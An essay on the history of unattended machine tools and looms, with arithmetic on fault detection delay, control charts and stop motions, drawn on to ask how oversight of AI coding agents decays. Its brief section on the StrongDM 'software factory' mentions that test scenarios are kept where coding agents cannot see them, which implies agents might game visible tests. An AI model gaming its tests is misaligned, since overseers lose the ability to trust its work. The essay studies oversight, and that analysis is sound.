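# Unattended Machine Tools and What Their History Says About Oversight of AI Systems

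## What unattended operation means and what can go wrong

Unattended operation means running a machine or a program without anyone watching it continuously. Metalworking shops have done it since the 1870s, when lathes driven by cams began making screws from bar stock with only occasional attention. Computer control later let some shops cut metal through nights and weekends. A few plants even switched off the lights, which is where the terms "lights-out manufacturing" and "dark factory" come from. Osmani notes in *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (2026) that the Japanese robot maker Fanuc has run such plants since 2001.

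Software firms have since borrowed the term for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a terminal or a browser. At StrongDM, a security software company, one team has agents write programs that no person reads. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) lists the team's rules, including "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) classifies this as level 5, the dark factory, on Dan Shapiro's five-level scale of AI-assisted programming.

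Oversight decay here means a decline over time in how often or how well people check an automated system that keeps working. It may occur when a machine works well enough that people can leave it alone. It is unclear whether the experience of factories with oversight decay, if they had it, can teach us about AI, because a screw machine repeats one cycle all day while an AI agent chooses its next step as it goes. But in both cases somebody pays a person to look for rare faults, and eventually wonders whether to keep paying.

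### The parts of a machinist's job

Unattended operation is a matter of degree, because a machinist does several tasks and automation takes them over one at a time. O*NET's *Computer Numerically Controlled Tool Operators*, an entry in the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists the tasks of people who run computer-controlled machine tools and scores the importance of each out of 100. The table groups some of those tasks into seven parts and adds the equipment that can take over each part.

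| Part of the job | Tasks and scores in O*NET | What can take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Lifting workpieces to the machine (80) | Bar feeder, pallet changer, robot |
| Setting the tool | Mounting and aligning tools and workpieces (91) | Mostly still a person, though a tool changer can swap tools that a person has prepared |
| Controlling the cut | Calculating speeds, feeds and the size of cuts (89) | Cams, later numerical control (coded instructions) |
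| Watching and listening | Listening for dull tools or vibration (89); comparing panel readings with specifications (85) | Process monitor |
| Stopping | Stopping the machine to unload it or change tooling (89) | Control program; stop motion when something goes wrong |
| Measuring | Measuring finished workpieces (94) | Automatic gauge |
| Repairing | Maintaining the machine and replacing broken tools (84) | Mostly still a person |

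A stop motion is a device that automatically halts a machine when something goes wrong, such as when a thread breaks in a loom. A process monitor is a sensor system that tracks a cutting operation and can stop it when readings go outside set limits.

These operators work with machines that control their own cut, but listening still scores as high as calculating speeds and feeds. In O*NET's survey, 16% of them called the job completely automated, 28% highly, 35% moderately and 11% not at all.

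Once a machine controls its own cut, an employer can split the remaining work between a setter, the skilled worker who prepares the machine, and a tender, the less skilled worker who feeds and watches it. Other devices then take over some of the tender's work. *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques*, a 1963 paper for labor arbitrators, describes a range of automation. At one end, a relay rings a bell or lights a lamp when the machine jams, so the operator no longer has to notice the jam. At the other, machines do all the routine physical and mental work, including setting themselves up and correcting their own errors.

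A machine can be called automated even if it runs unattended only briefly. *Single Station Manufacturing Cells*, a set of notes on Mikell Groover's textbook, counts a machine as automated if it can run unattended for longer than one work cycle, which may be under a minute for a small turned part.

StrongDM's software factory divides the work in the same way. Nobody reads the code, but somebody or something still has to check the product. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes how test scenarios do this. Simulated users run the scenarios thousands of times an hour against imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, and the scenarios are often stored where the coding agents cannot see them. In Willison's account, the engineers build the system that builds the code and then "semi-monitor" it, so they still have a job, somewhat like a setter's.

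### Three claims about what goes wrong

Arguments about automation often conflate three complaints: people lose the skill to intervene, discover faults later, and check less than they should. The cases in the following sections test each one separately.

Deskilling is the loss of skill from a job or a worker when a machine takes over the tasks that used that skill. A firm that replaces a machinist with a machine tender removes skill from the job, even though no worker has lost any. A machinist who stays on but only watches the machine may lose much of their skill. In either case, the person standing beside the machine when it fails may be unable to fix it.

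A fault discovered late has a long detection delay, which is the time between when the fault starts and when someone or something notices it. Silent faults are troublesome because they trigger no alarm, stoppage or failed test, so they last until a person happens to look or a customer complains. Osmani reports that Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, let agents write code for roughly four months without anyone reading it. Finding what had gone wrong then took painstaking debugging by hand.

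Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, usually after a run of good performance. It can be hard to tell how much checking is warranted. Dasgupta and Mandal (2008), in *Estimation of Process Parameters to Determine the Optimum Diagnosis Interval*, treat the gap between checks as a cost problem. Frequent inspection takes time and labor, sparse inspection risks a large batch of scrap, and the cheapest gap depends on how often the process fails. So if a machine really has become more reliable, checking it less often may be sensible.

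*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies similar reasoning to people in a flight simulation with one automated task. It calculates the best pattern of looking and scores the participants' actual pattern against it. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation scored worse. However, the model's best pattern is the same however reliable the automation is, so whether participants count as complacent depends partly on the choice of model. Some researchers object to the word itself. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki (2000), who argue that calling behavior complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals." The objection has some force when an employer has given one person more machines than anyone could watch.

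Each of these problems can occur without the others. A tender who never learned to set a tool may still know within a second that one has broken, because the machine has stopped. A master machinist who inspects a machine every hour, on a schedule that suits it, will sometimes find a fault that began fifty-five minutes earlier. Someone else may ignore a machine for a month in which nothing breaks, which is complacency without late discovery.

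Skill does not prevent complacency either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found it in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not overcome it. It appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one for a person's attention. Machinists have such tasks, including setting up future jobs while machines are running, which has a score of 77 in O*NET.

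These problems can also make one another worse, as Bainbridge (1983) argued about process plants in *Ironies of Automation*. But they need different remedies, since retraining the operator does not fix a missing sensor.

### The arithmetic of late detection

The basic relation is short:

bad output = production rate × detection delay

A machine that makes one part every 30 seconds makes 120 an hour. If someone checks it once an hour, a fault can produce anywhere from almost no bad parts to 120, depending on how soon the next check comes. If faults are equally likely to begin at any moment, they run for half an hour on average before a check finds them, which comes to 60 bad parts.

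That figure holds only if the fault ruins every part and the check always catches it. Many faults are intermittent, so an inspector who checks a single part may pick a good one. Dasgupta and Mandal give an example in which every tenth item is checked. The 17th item is the first bad one, and only some of the items after it are bad. The 20th happens to be good, so the process passes. The 30th is bad and the inspector catches it, but four more items come off before the line can stop, so the fault lasts 18 items, from the 17th to the 34th.

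In their model, if a fraction π of the parts is bad once the fault has begun, the number of extra checks before discovery averages (1 − π)/π. Apply that to the machine with the hourly check, with one part inspected each time and an immediate stop on discovery:

| Share of parts that the fault ruins | Average delay | Parts made meanwhile | Bad parts among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 hours | 60 | 60 |
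| Half | 1.5 hours | 180 | 90 |
| One in ten | 9.5 hours | 1,140 | 114 |

The milder fault lasts nineteen times as long. It produces less than twice as many bad parts, but they are mixed in with a thousand good ones, and someone has to decide whether to sort them. Dasgupta and Mandal cite a rule from Nayebpour and Woodall that the batch should be sorted if inspecting one item costs no more than π times the cost of letting a bad one through, where π is the fraction of parts that are bad. If one part in ten is bad, sorting is worthwhile when an escaped bad part costs at least ten times as much as an inspection.

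Modern Machine Shop's *Multiple Machine Operation* calls it common for one operator to run several machines. Its columnist would bet that most US companies use at least some of their operators this way, though that is an informed guess rather than a count. If a check takes five minutes and the operator does nothing else, a fault on a single machine lasts at most five minutes and makes at most 10 bad parts, or 5 on average. With twelve machines, the operator checks each one once an hour, and a fault makes up to 120 bad parts, or 60 on average. Twelve machines also have twelve times as many faults, so the shop makes twelve times the parts and 144 times the scrap, even though the operator is checking as hard as before.

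When two machines need attention at once, one has to wait, which engineers call machine interference. *Wage Incentive Payment for Multiple Machine Assignments*, a Georgia Tech thesis, charts the unavoidable idle time when one operator tends groups of 4 to 100 machines.

A machine that stops itself after a fault mostly loses output instead of making scrap. Suppose a device stops the machine after one bad part, and the operator still comes by once an hour. The shop then scraps one part per fault and loses, on average, the 60 parts the machine would have made while idle. Most owners would accept that trade, and lost output at least appears in the day's figures.

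But the device only responds to faults it can sense. Suppose it catches nine faults in ten and misses the tenth. The average fault now produces about 7 bad parts instead of 60. Faults the device catches contribute nine-tenths of a part to that average, and those it misses contribute 6. If a bell also calls the operator to a stopped machine, the hourly round may start to seem like a waste of time. But if the owner cuts it to one round every ten hours, each missed fault produces 600 bad parts on average, and the overall average rises to about 61, which wipes out the saving in scrap.

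The supply of material limits how long a machine can run unattended and how many parts it can spoil. In *Single Station Manufacturing Cells*, a machine's unattended time is the sum of the cycle times of the parts it can store. A machine with a 30-second cycle and room for 960 blanks can run alone for eight hours and, at worst, spoil all 960.

### What the evidence can show

The sources for these cases vary widely. Patents and manuals describe what a device should do, but not whether tenders kept it switched on. Plant surveys record who did which job at the time of the visit. Accident reports can give a close estimate of how long a fault went undetected, but they cover faults that ended badly, so they don't show how long ordinary faults go undetected. Researchers measure attention mainly in experiments that last hours rather than years, with volunteers who know they are being studied. Usage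 logs from AI tools cover far more people and can record every approval, but a click on "approve" does not prove that anyone read the request.

Firms and governments have recorded output and cost far more often than how closely anyone watched the work. For its 1899 study *Hand and Machine Labor*, the US Commissioner of Labor's office spent five years dividing the production of particular goods into individual operations. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *Mechanization Takes Command*, call the study unprecedented for its time. The office's agents noted which tool or machine performed each operation and whether it used steam or other inanimate power. A historian can learn from these entries what cut a screw thread, but not how often anyone checked it.

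The habit persists. McCarthy judges a software factory by its spending, and says a team that has not spent at least $1,000 per engineer that day on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill, has "room for improvement". Osmani objects that pushing up token use shrinks the part of the system that any person still understands, which is harder to measure.

For most of the factory cases, then, the closest thing to a measure of attention is how long faults lasted. It is a rough measure, since a fault can last a week because nobody looked, or because someone who inspected a part every day happened to pick good ones.

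## The automatic screw machine, 1871 to the 1920s

Around 1870, a worker at the American Watch Company in Waltham, Massachusetts, made watch screws one at a time on a small bench lathe. Marsh, who designed machines for the factory, describes the routine in *The Evolution of Automatic Machinery as Applied to the Manufacture of Watches* (1896). The worker clamped a wire in the lathe, cut its end down to form the body of the screw, and turned the lathe by hand while running a threading die onto it. Too much force when the die reached the shoulder under the head would twist the screw off. The worker then cut most of the way through the wire, ran the screw into a tapped hole in a metal plate, and twisted it free. Once the plate was full, a second machine sawed slots in the heads and a boy took the screws out. According to the American Precision Museum's *Automatic Lathe, 1871*, a worker with a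 boy to move the material could make at most 1,500 screws a day this way.

The automatic screw machine took over all of these motions, including the delicate one at the shoulder. People still had to supply the wire, sharpen the tools and inspect the screws.

### How the machine makes a screw

The machine is a lathe with an extra shaft. Cams on that shaft, which are wheels or drums with shaped surfaces, push the other parts back and forth as it turns. Spencer, in *Improvement in machines for making metal screws* (1873), gives this sequence:

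1. A cam moves a sleeve that grips the metal bar by friction. The sleeve pushes the bar through the open chuck, the clamp that holds the work, until enough for one screw sticks out.
2. A second cam closes the jaws of the chuck on the bar. The feed sleeve slides back along the bar, ready for the next push. The chuck keeps rotating throughout.
3. A third cam drives a slide toward the bar. The slide carries the turret, a revolving holder with several tools, and the first tool cuts the bar down to size. The slide's back-and-forth motion also works a ratchet that turns the turret to the next tool.
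4. The turret brings up the threading die and holds it still, so the rotating bar screws itself into the die. Earlier machines had to stop and reverse the bar to get the die off again. Spencer's machine lets go of the die and spins it in the same direction as the bar, but faster, so it unscrews itself.
5. Another cam brings in a tool from the side, which shapes the head and cuts the screw off. The chuck opens and the cycle starts again.

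Spencer's camshaft turned quickly between cuts and slowed down as a tool approached the work, according to the trade manual *Automatic Screw Machines* (Hamilton and Jones, 1916). Metal strips on the cams set the length and speed of each cut, so a new job meant changing the strips.

The cams fix when each motion happens, whether or not the previous one worked. If the first tool snaps, the die still comes forward on time and meets a bar that is too thick. Danforth's *An Elementary Outline Of Mechanical Processes* says such a machine "continues work unattended" until it has used up its rod, usually about 16 feet long. If each part took an inch of rod and 30 seconds, the machine would make 192 parts in 96 minutes.

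### Who built the first one

According to Marsh, Charles Vander Woerd, a supervisor at the American Watch Company, built his automatic screw machine in 1871, and it was still in constant use when Marsh wrote. It made jewel screws, which the factory needed in large numbers and which were so small that a machine could make them more easily than a person could. The company kept the design secret instead of patenting it, and let very few of its own people see it. The American Precision Museum calls the machine "almost certainly the first" automatic lathe.

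Christopher Spencer of Hartford, Connecticut, applied for his patent in March 1873 and received it that September. The museum credits him with the first automatic lathe that anyone could buy, also in 1873. Spencer's machine could make a wider variety of parts than Vander Woerd's but, unlike Vander Woerd's, did not slot the screw heads. Hamilton and Jones date the introduction of Spencer's machine to the early 1880s, about a decade too late for the invention. They may have meant when many shops began to use it.

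A third inventor complicates the museum's claim. Curtis, in *Improvement in machines for making machine-screws*, patented a cam-driven machine in October 1871, nearly two years before Spencer. It feeds the rod, cuts the thread, cuts the screw off, shapes and slots the head, and throws itself out of gear when the rod runs out. Marsh gives no month for Vander Woerd's machine, so either man could have been first that year. It is unclear whether anyone built Curtis's design. On this evidence, Vander Woerd had the earliest machine with a record of use, Curtis had a patent before Spencer, and Spencer had the first product on the market.

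Which machine came first also depends on what counts as automatic. Hamilton and Jones remark that some manufacturers called a machine automatic when others would have called it semi-automatic. In *Improvement in machines for making machine-screws*, Braun (1873) patented a machine for making set-screws. An operator still had to reverse it and swing each die into place, but the feed stopped by itself at the right length. Braun presented this as protection against "the inattention of the person in charge of the machine."

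### Setters and tenders

Marsh's account of Waltham shows that the number of machines per person rose as machines took over loading. The table includes machines for other watch parts, such as staffs (small axles), pinions (small gears) and balances (the wheels that regulate a watch).

| Waltham machine | Machines per person | What the person still did |
|---|---|---|
| Older staff-turning lathe | 1 | Fitted a driving clamp to every piece and took it off again |
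| Roughing machine, which cut blanks from wire | 6 to 8 | Looked after the machines, which stopped when the wire ran out |
| Balance-drilling machine | About 6 (two people shared 12 or more) | Put balances in and took them out |
| Self-feeding pinion cutters in a row | 6 or 7 | Moved along the row to tend each machine |
| Self-feeding balance lathe | "A number" | Mainly sharpened and replaced cutting tools |

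The company laid a track on the floor for the row of pinion cutters and gave the attendant a chair with grooved rollers, so she could glide from machine to machine without standing all day. The operator of another self-feeding pinion cutter, a circular one that Marsh designed, only loaded blanks and occasionally examined finished pinions.

The Charles River Museum's *Of Trenches & Timepieces* estimates that one operator with six of Vander Woerd's machines might make 50,000 to 60,000 screws a day, 33 to 40 times what a hand worker and an assistant could make. This estimate agrees with the American Precision Museum's figure of up to 8,000 to 10,000 a day per machine, but both are probably best cases. Marsh says another machine made 400 balance staffs a day at 90 seconds each, which implies a ten-hour day. To make 8,000 to 10,000 screws in ten hours, the screw machine must have made 13 to 17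 a minute. Marsh's own later design, which performed all the operations at once, made 12 a minute, though those screws were larger.

Hamilton and Jones say only that an attendant outside the watch factory looked after "quite a number" of machines. In their description of the cycle, the attendant's job is to insert a new bar. If each machine used up a bar in 96 minutes, as in the example above, someone looking after eight machines would have to load a new bar every 12 minutes.

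Setting up took much more knowledge. Hamilton and Jones give it a 49-page chapter and spend another 34 pages on cam design. Brown & Sharpe's machines, built in Providence, Rhode Island, used disk cams that were usually made for one part, so somebody had to design and cut a new set for most new jobs. The setter then had to fit the cams and tools, adjust the chuck's grip and the feed length, and run trial pieces. People at Waltham used to say that a newcomer could get one of Vander Woerd's pinion cutters into a "snarl" faster than any other machine. The first version of that machine had no separate depth adjustment for each cutter, which made accurate work difficult even for someone who understood it.

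Setting up was also expensive, so the machines suited long runs. Hamilton and Jones advise weighing the higher output against the cost of tools and the setup time, and say a hand-operated lathe may be better for a small order.

### Gauges and inspectors

Marsh thought machines made more uniform parts than people because people get tired, nervous or careless. Sometimes the improvement was large. For example, the studs that held a watch's hairspring were so short that workers struggled to grip them for drilling, and inspectors rejected many. Marsh reports that an automatic machine ended that problem while making a stud every six seconds.

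But the parts stay uniform only until the tools wear or chip. As a tool wears, it removes slightly less metal each time, so the parts slowly get thicker, while a chip changes them at once. At Vander Woerd's rates, a machine running for ten minutes with a chipped tool would make 130 to 170 bad screws, about as many screws as a worker could make by hand in an hour.

Variation in the material caused trouble too. Marsh explains that the early Waltham chuck closed by drawing back into a tapered hole. With a slightly larger blank, the chuck didn't draw back as far, so the blank stuck out more and the tool cut it thinner. Someone, probably the engineer Charles Moseley, redesigned the lathe so that the chuck stayed still and a sleeve moved over it. That removed one source of error, but a bar with an internal crack could still pass through the machine without affecting its motions.

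A shop that wanted to find such faults had to examine the parts. The quickest tool was a limit gauge, which for a round part can be a metal plate with two gaps. A good part fits through the larger gap but not the smaller one. The user doesn't have to read a scale, so a tender can learn the check in minutes. Gunmakers used gauges before automatic screw machines existed. Elisha Root had developed a system of them for Samuel Colt's armory in Hartford, where Spencer once worked.

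Gauges from different makers agree only if the makers share a standard of length. When the Hartford toolmaker Pratt & Whitney investigated its own standards, the same bar measured too long in some tests and too short in others. The firm backed three years of work by William Rogers of Harvard and George Bond to resolve the discrepancy. By 1916 Jones, of Hamilton and Jones, had written a separate manual on gauging.

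Shops checked parts in two stages, so nobody had to watch the cutting. In first-piece inspection, the setter or an inspector measured the first few parts, and the tender took over only when they were right. This caught a bad setting but not later changes such as tool wear. To catch those, a roving inspector went from machine to machine and gauged a few recent parts at each, or the tender gauged them between bars.

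Some machines that worked on several bars at once made sampling harder. The machine patented in *Automatic screw-machine* (Briggs, 1894) fed four bars together and had a separate set of tools for each. If one tool chipped, only one part in four would be bad. By the formula in the previous section, an inspector who took one part per visit would need three extra visits on average to find the fault. In National Acme's four-spindle machine, the bars moved in turn past the same tools, so a chipped tool would spoil every part and the first check would find it. But Hamilton and Jones considered multi-spindle machines generally less accurate than the best single-spindle ones.

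### Shewhart's control chart

A limit gauge sorts good parts from bad, but gives little warning that a machine is drifting toward bad ones. In May 1924 Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell telephone companies, proposed a chart that could. An inspector measures a small sample at regular intervals and plots its average between two limits:

limits = mean ± 3σ/√n

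Here the mean is the machine's normal average, σ is the standard deviation of individual parts, which measures how much they usually vary, and n is the number of parts in the sample. A sample average outside the limits is a reason to look for a cause, such as a worn tool.

Suppose a machine turns screws to a mean diameter of 0.2500 inches, with a standard deviation σ of 0.0005 inches. Averages of five screws have a standard deviation of σ/√5, so control limits set at three of these standard deviations are about 0.0007 inches on either side of the mean. If a worn tool increases the mean diameter by σ, the mean moves √5, or about 2.24, of these standard deviations closer to the upper limit, leaving it only 0.76 away. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, each sample average then has a probability of about 0.22 of exceeding that limit, so the chart takes 1/0.22, or about 4.5, samples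 on average to signal.

The next table compares this with gauging the same five parts, if the customer accepts anything within 0.0020 inches of the target.

| Shift in diameter | Parts outside the customer's limits | Chance that the gauge rejects at least one of five | Chance that the chart signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 inches (1σ) | 0.1% | 0.7% | 22% |
| 0.0010 inches (2σ) | 2.3% | 11% | 93% |
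| 0.0015 inches (3σ) | 16% | 58% | Over 99.9% |

With hourly samples and 120 parts an hour, the chart shows the smallest shift after about four hours on average. The machine makes about 480 parts in that time, and probably no more than one of them is outside the customer's limits. Detecting the same shift with the gauge would take about 150 samples. That delay hardly matters if the tool shifts no further, but worn tools usually get worse.

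The chart also discourages unnecessary adjustment. A conscientious tender might measure every part and correct the tool by the full error each time. Most of that error is chance, so each correction adds the last part's random error to the next part's. This doubles the variance and raises the standard deviation by 41%. A tender with a chart would leave the machine alone until a point fell outside the limits. Chance alone puts a point outside the limits about once in 370 samples, so a tender with eight machines, each sampled hourly, would get a false alarm about every 46 hours.

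A control chart takes more skill to use than a limit gauge, because the inspector must measure accurately and calculate averages. It also covers only what the inspector measures, so a chart of diameters won't reveal a missing slot. For the 53 years between Vander Woerd's machine and the first control chart, shops depended on gauges and on how often someone came by to use them.

### Where the skill went

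Marsh says that the company wanted special machines partly to remove the "necessity for special skill in the individual workman." The screw machine deskilled the job in the sense that the person tending it did not need a hand worker's touch with the die.

The US Hand and Machine Labor study of 1899 allows a broader comparison, though it covers manufacturing in general, not just screw machines. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024), in *De-skilling*, matched 4,398 operations, or small groups of operations, that workers had performed by both hand and machine methods, and classified the workers' job titles by skill. The table gives the average share of working time that went to skilled manual workers.

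| Operations | Hand method | Machine method |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43% | 12% |
| Those that used power under the machine method | 44% | 8% |
| Those that did not | 42% | 18% |

Less skilled workers did a larger share of the work in 36% of the operations, usually by replacing skilled workers completely. When Atack and colleagues weight the operations by time, the skilled workers' share of labor cost falls from 38% to 17%.

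However, powered machinery accounts for only about 16% of this deskilling. Because owners chose which operations to mechanize, a simple comparison could mislead, so Atack and colleagues predicted mechanization from the verbs in the descriptions of hand tasks. Engineers of the time could mechanize some kinds of action and not others. The division of labor, meaning how few of the tasks each worker performed, explains much more of the deskilling. In the table, the skilled share fell by more than half even where nobody used power. In earlier work, Atack and colleagues found that powered machinery also explains only a quarter to a third of the gain in productivity. Much of the deskilling of the tender's job therefore probably came from giving the setting to someone else, which was the employer's decision as well as a result of the cams.

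These figures probably exaggerate the loss. The government's agents sought out factories with the most advanced machinery, and Atack and colleagues think the data overstate deskilling in manufacturing as a whole. The figures also leave out operations that existed only under the machine method. These would tend to include cutting cams and setting up an automatic, so the comparison could miss skill that moved to toolmakers and setters. Shops needed those workers, and later needed inspectors who could keep a chart. But one setter could serve many machines, so shops did not need as many new skilled jobs as there had been old ones.

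Whether a tender could still become a setter probably depended on the machine. The attendants of the balance lathes at Waltham spent most of their time sharpening and replacing tools, which is part of a setter's work. A tender learned much less from loading blanks into a row of pinion cutters, and had few chances to practice setting up a machine that made the same screw for 25 years. Francis Pratt and Amos Whitney rose in this trade from workmen at Colt's armory to founders of Pratt & Whitney, but both had first served apprenticeships as machinists, which a tender's job did not require or provide. No one can tell from the 1899 study how many tenders were promoted, because it recorded job titles at one moment, and Congress later ordered the destruction of the forms that identified the factories.

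## Looms and machine tools that stop themselves

Textile mills had been giving each worker more machines for decades by the time one attendant at Waltham looked after six or more. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, calculates that an American weaver running seven or eight power looms in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth per hour as a weaver working a single handloom in 1802.

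A loom raises some of the lengthwise threads, called the warp, and sends a shuttle through the gap. The shuttle carries a bobbin of crosswise thread, the weft, and each trip is called a pick. Power looms automated these steps, but weavers still had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken threads and notice when something went wrong.

These jobs limit how many looms one person can run. Suppose a loom runs for five minutes before its bobbin empties, and the weaver takes half a minute to replace it. If the stops are perfectly staggered, then:

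looms per weaver = (running time + repair time) / repair time = 5.5 / 0.5 = 11

A slower weaver who takes a minute can manage only six looms. In practice both would manage fewer, because threads break at random and two looms sometimes stop at once.

### The stretch-out at Lowell

Most weavers at the Lawrence Company in Lowell, Massachusetts, ran two looms until 1842. When a depression hit early that year, the Lowell mills tried different loom speeds and numbers of looms per weaver, and settled on three looms each. Such increases became known as the stretch-out. The weavers could not keep up at first, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15%. About a year and a half later, the looms were back at their old speed and each made nearly as much cloth as before.

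Bessen studied payroll records of each weaver's monthly output in one 144-loom room at the Lawrence Company, from December 1833 to December 1855. From 1835 to 1855, the average number of looms per weaver rose from 1.8 to 3.4. Output per loom barely changed, from 3.9 to 3.8 yards an hour, so each weaver made about 80% more cloth.

He tested four explanations for the increase:

- **Dearer labor.** Rising wages give an owner a reason to use more looms per worker. But weavers' hourly wages rose only 9.6%, and Bessen estimates that this would have raised looms per weaver by just 1.3%.
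- **Inventions.** The mill kept the same looms throughout. It added an automatic tension adjustment in 1835 and a better machine for preparing cotton in 1844. After allowing for each weaver's experience, Bessen finds that such changes added at most about 7% to output over the twenty years.
- **Effort.** If weavers had simply worked harder for more money, their output should have been highest in June and July 1842, before the mill cut the rate it paid per piece of cloth. Instead it showed no clear trend until it rose in early 1844.
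- **Skill.** New weavers might keep a loom running only 20% of the time. They improved over six months or more, and those with three or four looms took longer than those with two.

The table shows how much each source contributed to the yearly growth in cloth per weaver-hour, in percentage points. Bessen's figures for the century are rougher than those for Lowell.

| Source | Lowell weave room, 1835–1855 | US weaving of coarse cotton, whole century |
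|---|---|---|
| Dearer labor | 0.1 | 0.1 at most |
| Inventions and other changes | 0.3 at most | 2.1 |
| Learning on the job | About 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Better machines therefore mattered more than skill over the century, but skill accounts for most of the growth at Lowell. Bessen calculates the Lowell figure for learning by subtracting the other sources of growth, so it could include some extra effort. He accepts that weavers may also have worked harder, but argues that this helped only once they had the skill.

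Weavers with three looms had to anticipate stoppages, catch errors early and decide which loom to attend to first. The published version of the study, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen, 2012), concludes that better workers spent less time monitoring the looms. Each loom's output held up even though it got less attention, so this looks more like expertise than complacency. However, the payroll recorded yards of cloth rather than flaws, so quality may have fallen without affecting these figures.

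The mill lost about 15% of a year's output per loom when it trained a weaver. Bessen argues that training became worthwhile in 1842 because weavers were staying longer and cloth had become cheaper relative to wages, which reduced the value of the lost output. Before the change, most weavers were literate farm girls who worked at Lowell temporarily. Afterwards, the mills increasingly hired local residents, including Irish and illiterate workers (Bessen, 2003, *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*). Local workers stayed longer, although literate workers learned faster.

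### How a loom detects a broken thread

The Lowell weavers probably had to spot a broken weft themselves. Inventors in England had developed a device for this, the weft fork, in the 1830s, but Bessen finds that American mills did not use it widely until the 1870s.

Three stop motions dealt with the main faults:

| Device | What stops the loom | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Protector, used in Britain from 1796 | The shuttle is not where it should be after a pick | The loom strikes a trapped shuttle and may break hundreds of threads |
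| Weft fork, 1830s | The weft is missing | The loom runs on without weft, and the weaver may have to back it up hundreds of picks |
| Warp stop motion, in regular use from the 1890s | A warp thread breaks | The cloth has a gap, or the loose end tangles with other threads |

In a common type of weft fork, the weft tilts a small pivoting fork after each pick. If the thread is missing, the fork stays in place and catches a lever that stops the loom. The warp stop motion has a thin piece of steel, called a drop wire, hanging on each warp thread. When a thread breaks, its wire drops and blocks a moving bar, which stops the loom. The looms in Bessen's study had around 1,800 warp threads, so a full set of drop wires would mean around 1,800 detectors for a single kind of fault.

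Before looms had detectors for broken warp threads, many workers did little except watch for breaks, according to AllAboutLean's *The Toyoda Model G Loom (with Videos)*. But the detectors required someone to pass every warp thread through its own wire, and the extra contact made the threads more likely to break, so mills had to coat them more heavily with starch. Bessen finds that, for coarse cloth, this extra labor largely canceled the gain in productivity.

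### The Northrop loom

Weavers still had to replace bobbins on looms with stop motions. Feller (1966), in *The Draper Loom in New England Textiles, 1894–1914*, reports that each loom needed about 100 replacements a day, and that the most common estimate was that a weaver could run six ordinary looms. *Labor-Saving Looms* (Draper, 1907), a catalogue from the largest American loom maker, lists 15 steps for replacing one bobbin, including sucking the new thread through a hole in the shuttle.

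James Northrop, a mechanic at the Draper works in Hopedale, Massachusetts, developed a loom that changed its own bobbins. When a fork detected that the weft had run out, the loom's next forward movement pushed a full bobbin into the shuttle and knocked the empty one out. The shuttle then threaded itself. The company tested the loom in a Fall River mill and in its own 80-loom room, then began taking orders in 1894.

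Before the invention, weavers came to each loom about every six minutes to change the bobbin, and could look over the cloth while they were there. A Northrop loom held 25 bobbins, enough for two and a half hours. At 190 picks a minute and 50 picks to the inch, an ordinary loom could weave up to 23 inches of cloth with a broken warp thread before the next bobbin change. A Northrop loom could weave nearly 16 yards before it needed refilling, if nothing else brought the weaver over. Draper explains that the company added the warp stop motion because weavers now had less chance to watch the cloth.

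The catalogue reports weavers running 16 to 28 Northrop looms in most mills, and up to 40 in one. Draper was selling the looms and chose which reports to print, so these were probably among the better results. Sometimes other workers also took over part of the weavers' job. In one room, six weavers ran 36 looms each while four boys loaded the bobbins. The weavers had previously run 24 looms each and loaded their own bobbins, so the same 216 looms would have needed nine weavers. The new arrangement used ten people instead of nine, though the mill presumably paid the boys less.

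### Toyoda's looms

In Japan, Sakichi Toyoda completed a power loom with a weft stop motion in 1897. One person could run three or four of these looms, according to the Toyota Commemorative Museum of Industry and Technology's *Toyoda Power Loom*. By 1905 Toyoda's company was selling a loom that also stopped when a warp thread broke. According to the summary in Toyota's *Section 1. The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda*, its manual said that nobody had to watch the loom constantly.

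Sakichi's son Kiichiro then led work on a loom that also changed its own shuttles. According to Toyota's *Section 3. Kiichiro Toyoda Invents the Automatic Loom*, the team had two or three breakdowns a month with 20 looms. In the first large trial, in the spring of 1924, it ran 200 looms, and breakdowns increased more than tenfold, which was too many for regular production. The team corrected the faults and finished a redesigned prototype that July. The trial shows why a breakdown rate per machine that is acceptable in a small group may be too high in a large one.

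The new loom, the Type G, went into production in November 1925. The Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers' heritage listing, *Non-Stop Shuttle Change Toyoda Automatic Loom, Type G*, credits the loom with changing shuttles without slowing down and stopping when either kind of thread broke. Kiichiro also designed a shuttle holder that accepted a shuttle only if the operator had positioned it exactly, which prevented positioning mistakes so that nobody had to detect them.

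The number of looms per weaver rose along with these changes:

| Loom | Place and period | Looms per weaver |
|---|---|---|
| Power loom | Lowell, 1835 | 1.8 |
| Same model of loom | Lowell, 1855 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary loom | United States, about 1880 | About 6 |
| Northrop loom | United States, 1900s | Usually 16 to 28 |
| Toyoda power loom | Japan, late 1890s | 3 to 4 |
| Toyoda Type G | Japan, late 1920s and early 1930s | 30 to 50 |

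The last figure comes from *Group Running of Looms*, by the Toyota Commemorative Museum of Industry and Technology. The table can't show how much of each increase came from the stop motions, because automatic bobbin or shuttle changing, better yarn and greater skill also helped.

### Taiichi Ohno's machine shop

As an engineer at the Toyoda textile company, Taiichi Ohno saw one worker run up to 20 automatic looms. He later managed the machining plant at Toyota's Koromo car factory and thought it inefficient for each machinist to operate only one machine. In August 1949 Toyota merged its engine and powertrain machining into one plant, and Ohno began to study how one person could run several machine tools. Toyota's *Section 7. Modernization of Facilities* describes what running several machines at once required.

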